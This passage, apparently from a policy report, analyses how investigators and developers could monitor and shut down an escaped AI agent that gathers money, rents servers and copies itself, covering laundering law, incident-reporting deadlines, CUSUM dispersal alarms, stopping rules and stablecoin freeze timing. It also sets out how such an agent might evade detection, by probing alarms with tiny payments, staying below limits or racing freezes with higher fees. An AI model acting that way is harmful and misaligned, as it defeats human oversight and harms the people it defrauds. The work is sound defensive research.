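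It is less clear whether the money counts as criminal. British law defines criminal property as a person's benefit from conduct that is an offence. Most serious offences require a guilty mind, so if an agent took the $40,000 by deception and no human intended it, there may not have been an offence yet. The bank would then have nothing to seek consent for. A person who later learned where the money came from and kept it might then commit an offence. American reporting rules partly avoid this problem because they also cover transactions with no apparent lawful purpose.

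### Whether a developer may let its own agent run

Keep-open protection applies to financial institutions, and there appears to be no equivalent for an AI developer that leaves an escaped agent running to see whom it contacts.

The developer has the most freedom to watch while the agent stays on the developer's own machines, and less if the agent is breaking into other people's systems or spending their money. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which a developer that only wants to watch may not have. Negligence is a more obvious risk. A victim could argue that the developer knew about the agent on Monday, could have stopped it that afternoon, and let it run until Friday. A letter from the police would help the developer explain the decision but wouldn't cancel the victim's claim.

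A British developer that suspects the agent is paying for its model access with stolen money could also need consent to accept the payment, because the laundering offences apply to everybody. IT and software firms made 12 consent requests in 2024–25, according to the National Crime Agency.

A cautious developer could model its approach on the keep-open request. The developer would ask the police for a written request with a purpose and an end date, block the agent from harming third parties, and keep the power to stop it at any moment. If the developer can't block the harm, I think it should stop the agent, even if investigators might learn more by letting it run.

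### Incident-reporting deadlines

Some developers also have to report serious incidents within days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required this of developers of the largest models since January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines.

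| Rule | Incident | Time to tell the authority |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
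| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The California definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that has quietly gathered $40,000 would probably not qualify. Under the EU code, the developer has five days to report if the weights have left its systems. If the agent only rents servers and calls the model through the paid interface, the developer may have nothing to report.

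These deadlines limit how long a developer can keep an incident from the government, but they do not themselves require it to switch the agent off or tell the public. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so filing one does not have to alert the agent. OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had used a stranger's test wallet. A 15-day deadline would not have made it look sooner, because the period starts when the developer learns of the incident.

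The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office, neither of which would normally run the financial investigation. An official who doesn't know about the watch could contact the cloud provider or press the developer to shut the agent down. The developer's report should therefore name the investigators and ask the office to speak to them before contacting anyone else.

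## Signs of dispersal and rules for ending observation

Watching a network soon stops being useful once it disperses, meaning that its money, copies or contacts split into parts that existing tracing no longer reaches. Investigators will rarely see anyone decide to disperse, but they may see the effects in payments, server records and messages. All of these effects also have ordinary causes.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What helps to tell them apart |
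|---|---|---|
| Known wallets suddenly pay many new recipients | Refunds, or a batch of small jobs | Whether the recipients had any history before the payment |
| One balance moves into many wallets | A separate wallet for each client, or a precaution against theft | Whether the new wallets start doing business or sit still |
| Dormant accounts receive money | Seasonal work, or a renewal fee | Whether several wake up on the same day |
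| Members rent servers from several new providers | A price rise or an outage at the old provider | Whether the old provider's other customers are leaving too |
| Stablecoins become assets nobody can freeze | Network fees, or a supplier who wants ether | The size of the swap compared with normal fees |
| Known members fall silent together | A crash, expired credit, or the planned end of a run | Whether unrelated accounts at the same provider stopped too |

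Conversion is the most urgent sign because it rules out a freeze. According to Protos' *‘Bad actor’ Circle slammed for letting stolen $3M USDC sit unfrozen*, hackers use ether and DAI, a stablecoin that cannot be frozen.

Investigators who wait for a mixer to appear will probably miss most dispersals. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced $4.05 billion that left Ethereum addresses before the issuers of the stablecoins USDT and USDC froze them. Only 1% went to mixers and swap services that don't check identity, while 7.6% went to exchanges that comply with the rules. Most of the rest went to unlabelled addresses, so the mixers' true share could be higher.

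Two signs of dispersal on the same day may have a common cause. An outage at a hosting company could make members fall silent and rent servers elsewhere, even if they had not noticed an investigation.

### Turning a daily count into an alarm

Suppose the known wallets in a network normally pay 4 new recipients a day between them, and investigators expect about 12 a day if it scatters. An alarm for any day slightly above normal would sound constantly, but an alarm only for extremely busy days could miss a steady rise. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several days. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard version for counts:

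new total = old total + today's count − *k*, or 0 if that is negative

*k* = (12 − 4) / ln(12 / 4) = 8 / 1.099 = 7.28

The reference value *k* is the count that favors neither of the two averages. Counts above *k* raise the total, and counts below it reduce the total. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*, which ran this test on daily patient counts, rounded reference values of 1 or more to the nearest whole number. The same rounding gives 7 here.

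If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5, a short series works like this:

| Day | New recipients | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 7 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 7 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 7 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 7 = −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 7 = 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 11 | 2 + 11 − 7 = 6 | 6, alarm |

The small excess on day 3 disappears the next day. Days 5 and 6 set off the alarm together, although neither reached 12.

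A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real dispersal. The next table shows the averages for two invented networks that each pay 4 new recipients a day on average. In the steady one, payments are independent, so the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. The other pays about 3 new recipients on most days and about 13 on one random day in ten, as a business that pays its contractors in batches might.

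| Alarm threshold | Days between false alarms, steady network | Days between false alarms, batch payer | Days to detect a rise to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 109 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 740 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 10 | Over 70,000 | 46 | 2.6 |

A threshold of 5 gives one false alarm in two years for the steady network, with a delay of less than two days, but a false alarm every 15 days for the batch payer. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) notes that most research on such charts assumes the counts stay Poisson even after the average changes. Payment counts often don't fit this assumption, so investigators should first run the test on old data to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

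They also need a good estimate of the normal average. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 200 baseline observations, but six weeks gives only 42 daily observations. If the steady network's true average is 5 rather than the estimated 4, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 95 days instead of every 740.

Investigators can choose a threshold based on how often they can accept a false alarm. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* set its threshold to allow one false alarm every 52 weeks. Investigators who plan to watch for only ten days can accept more frequent false alarms. With an average of 109 days between them, the chance of one within ten days is about 9%.

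The test takes much longer to detect a gradual dispersal. If the steady network raised its rate from 4 new recipients a day to only 6, the test would take about 22 days to detect the change with a threshold of 5. By then the network would have paid about 130 new recipients.

### A stopping rule for the whole investigation

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to act on it. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends observation and starts intervention. For the earlier network with 58 known wallets and an estimated 42 missing, a full rule might look like this:

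| Condition | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | A threat to someone's safety, a new break-in, or theft from a bystander | Observation ends at once, and anyone on the team can end it |
| Alarm | The CUSUM total reaches 5 and another sign appears within a day | The named decision-maker has one hour to choose |
| Money | $10,000 has moved beyond the reach of any freeze | Observation ends |
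| Members | Investigators know of 80 active wallets, or their estimate of missing members rises three times in a row | Observation ends |
| Time | Seven days | Observation ends |
| Silence | The decision-maker does not answer within the hour | Observation ends |

The numbers are illustrative. The growth model gave seven days as the best time to act against this network, but it assumed no risk of alerting the network, so a real limit should probably be shorter. The money limit should cover total losses since observation began, because a daily limit would let the total keep growing.

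The decision-maker should be one named person who does not run the investigation and so has less to lose if it ends early. In Fast and Furious, several people could have ended the operation and none did. The decision-maker should also have a deputy, who could have the power to end observation but not to extend it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a similarly limited emergency body at the crypto exchange Curve, which can stop some token payouts but cannot block deposits or withdrawals.

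The companies involved need instructions beforehand if they are to act when they hear nothing from investigators. A hosting company could agree to suspend the known servers at six every evening unless investigators renew their request to wait. Observation would then end even if the investigators all forgot or fell ill.

This is harder to arrange with some stablecoin issuers. PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company’s Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026) reports that Circle, which issues USDC, freezes wallets only at the direction of law enforcement or the courts. In April 2026, thieves who stole from Drift Protocol moved around $230 million in USDC between blockchains over several hours. Critics said Circle could have stopped the transfers, while others argued that intervening would have exposed it to legal risk. Investigators who want USDC frozen by default therefore need a signed order or request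 before the deadline.

### Why the limits come first, and how they can go wrong

Investigators should set limits on observation before it starts, because there is nearly always a good argument for one more day. The next payee may be the ringleader, and after weeks of work it is tempting to wait and find out. The people harmed by waiting, such as the agent's next victims, take no part in the decision. Limits are harder to adjust to suit the leads if they are set before anyone knows what the leads look like. Setting them early also lets investigators tell banks and hosting companies how long they will have to wait.

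The main objection to a rigid rule is that a false alarm can end a good investigation. Suppose investigators watch for all six signs, and each gives a false alarm once every 100 days on average. Over ten days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%. If the rule requires two different signs on the same day, and the signs are independent, false alarms would end observation only about once every 670 days. But if a real dispersal showed only one sign, observation would continue until another limit was reached.

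The agent could also set off an alarm deliberately. On a blockchain with low fees, it could send a cent to each of 50 strangers and see whether anything happens. If its servers went down an hour later, any surviving copies would know that somebody had been watching and roughly what had triggered the response. Or the agent could stay just below the limits, if it knew or guessed them.

Some simple precautions make this harder. Investigators can keep the limits confidential and count only recipients who get at least $20, so 50 fake recipients would cost the agent $1,000. After an alarm, they can start with steps the agent can't see, such as updating the list of wallets and checking whether unrelated accounts show the same pattern. A wealthy network could still afford to pay a few real strangers every day as cover.

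Letting the decision-maker overrule the limits whenever they seem wrong would bring back the problem the limits were meant to solve. A better compromise is to let the decision-maker end observation early for any good reason, but extend it only once, in writing, and only after an alarm that turned out to have an ordinary cause. No extension should be possible after serious harm. The rule makes it easier to end observation than to extend it because the target can copy itself.

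### Partial steps

The response to a doubtful alarm can stop short of a full shutdown. *SoK* (2024), a review of bridges between blockchains, lists ways to limit losses, including a maximum transfer size, tighter security for large transfers, and a longer window for detecting fraud. During an attack on the crypto exchange Balancer in November 2025, a governance board temporarily stopped major tokens from leaving the Gnosis bridge, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*.

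For a flagged agent, the equivalents depend on who controls the asset:

- A cloud provider can stop the account from adding machines while the existing ones keep running.
- An exchange can hold withdrawals above a certain amount for a day.
- A developer that runs the model can block payments to new recipients but allow the regular ones.
- A stablecoin issuer has a blunter tool, because freezing an address stops all of that token from leaving it.

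Nobody can put a spending limit on ether in the agent's own wallet from outside.

A limit on new servers is often the most useful of these steps because it slows the network's growth and leaves existing payments visible. The limit could alert the agent, but the agent is less likely to notice a cap set just above its normal use, since it reaches that cap only when it tries to expand.

### What leaves before a freeze takes effect

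To freeze an agent's stablecoins, investigators must persuade the issuer, the issuer must authorise the freeze, and the blockchain must process it, all before the agent moves the money.

Freezing USDT involves an unusual delay because its issuer, Tether, uses a wallet that needs several signatures. A proposed freeze appears on the ledger before the final approval puts it into effect, so the target can see it in advance. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* reports that Tether defends this arrangement as a trade-off that protects a system worth over $100 billion from abuse.

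Two groups have measured how much money leaves in that gap:

| | Wu and colleagues | BlockSec |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum and Tron |
| Period | November 2017 to August 2025 | November 2017 to February 2026 |
| Money that left | $73.7 million | $215.5 million, including $83.1 million on Ethereum |
| Cases | 116 episodes of transfers | 449 of 8,310 freeze proposals |
| Timing | Median of 5.3 hours between proposal and freeze | Median of 77 minutes from proposal to first transfer |

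The figures for Ethereum are fairly close, given the different periods and methods. BlockSec, which published *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), sells monitoring tools. Neither count can fully separate flight from payments the owner would have made anyway. The fastest transfer came three seconds after the proposal, which suggests either software watching for it or a coincidence. In the largest case, $37.3 million left within four minutes.

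Targets moved money during the gap in only about 5% of BlockSec's cases. Some of the others had no money left to move, and many probably weren't watching the ledger. An AI agent could easily check it every few seconds, so investigators should assume it might react much faster than the typical target.

Circle can freeze an address in a single transaction, so USDC has no public proposal stage. Even so, 18.7% of the frozen USDC addresses that Wu and colleagues studied were already empty when the freeze took effect, compared with 7.3% for USDT. The USDC figure is based on only 123 addresses, 23 of which were empty.

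The last delay comes from the blockchain. A freeze is an ordinary transaction, and the companies that assemble blocks usually favour transactions with higher fees. In one case, a freeze had been visible for 22 minutes when the target submitted a transfer of 100,000 USDT with a much higher fee. The transfer went through within ten seconds, while the freeze took more than three hours. Eight other USDT freezes failed because the issuer had not allowed enough computation for them to run. Issuers can reduce these problems by paying higher fees and sending the freeze privately to the block builders.

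Such races are rare, and most money leaves much earlier. Wu and colleagues found only nine episodes in which money left within about four minutes of the freeze, worth $25.7 million in total. About $181 million left earlier than that but within 26.5 hours of the freeze, and $1.63 billion left between 26.5 hours and 88 days before it. These totals include ordinary spending because the researchers counted any large enough burst of transfers.

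The ledger can't show how long investigators waited for the issuer to agree to a freeze. AMLBot's *$650,000 USDT Stolen While The Owner Was Traveling* says there is no standard timeline and describes a case in which Tether froze the money within a few days of the victim first contacting the firm. The freeze succeeded because the thief had left all the money in place.

Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* compares how long frozen addresses had been in use with how much of their money had already left:

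| Time from first money received to freeze | Already gone, Ethereum | Already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| Over 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery's data don't fully support its conclusion that Tether's success depends almost entirely on speed. The owner of an account in use for six months will normally have spent most of what it received, whether or not they feared a freeze. The table is therefore better evidence that old accounts have little left to freeze than that freezing them sooner would have saved the money that had already left.

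Freezing quickly also harms innocent targets, because a release can take months. By 12 August 2026, Tether had released 1,303 of the addresses it had frozen, after a median of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. BlockSec gives a much shorter median of 18.2 days, but it counts only addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025, which leaves out the longest waits.

Bitquery calls the released addresses false positives, partly because labelling companies had flagged only four of them as illicit. But the lack of a flag is weak evidence of innocence, because those companies had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that stayed frozen. Some releases surely corrected mistakes, and a payee whose role is still unclear could easily be frozen by mistake too.

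### Acting on wallets, servers and people together

Because freezes are delayed, the order of the final steps matters. If investigators first asked Tether to freeze the wallets, every member that reads the ledger would see the proposed freeze, perhaps hours before it took effect. If they stopped only the servers, surviving copies with the same keys could empty the wallets. If they started by questioning a front, that person could warn the agent or restart it later. A workable plan is to prepare everything quietly, then take all the visible steps within an hour.

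| Time | Step | Can the network see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Days before | Get legal orders, and agree on a time with issuers, exchanges, hosting companies and the developer | Only if somebody talks |
| That morning | Update the lists of wallets and servers, and check when members next expect to hear from each other | No |
| Start | Hosting companies disconnect the known machines and preserve their disks and memory, while the developer blocks access to the model | Yes, once a member misses a message |
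| Within minutes | Issuers freeze tokens and exchanges hold balances | Yes |
| Within the hour | Officers approach the people who could restart the agent | Yes |

With USDT, the servers should go offline just before the freeze proposals appear, because a disconnected agent can't respond to them. The signers should also be ready to approve all the proposals together, so that the first freezes don't alert whoever controls the other wallets.

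The preserved memory may contain the wallets' keys. If a court has authorised it, investigators can use those keys to move the money to a wallet of their own. This works even for ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze, but a surviving copy with the same keys may move the money first.

If ten companies each have a 95% chance of acting on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Investigators should therefore decide beforehand which companies are worth postponing for. A late exchange that holds $300 should not delay everything, but it may be worth waiting an hour for the company that hosts the machine that starts new copies. If investigators are ending observation because of an alarm or serious harm, they should act with whoever is ready.

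Only people who could restart the agent need a visit in the first hour, if there is enough evidence to justify it. A freelancer who once built a website can wait for a phone call the next day.

Investigators can keep learning from frozen wallets, because a freeze stops money from leaving an address but not from arriving. Bitquery found that 2,912 frozen addresses later received a total of $918 million. If an unknown copy regularly sends its earnings to the flagged agent, its next payment may arrive after the freeze and reveal its address. Most payments that arrive after a freeze probably come from customers who don't know about it, so investigators should warn known customers before they lose their money too.
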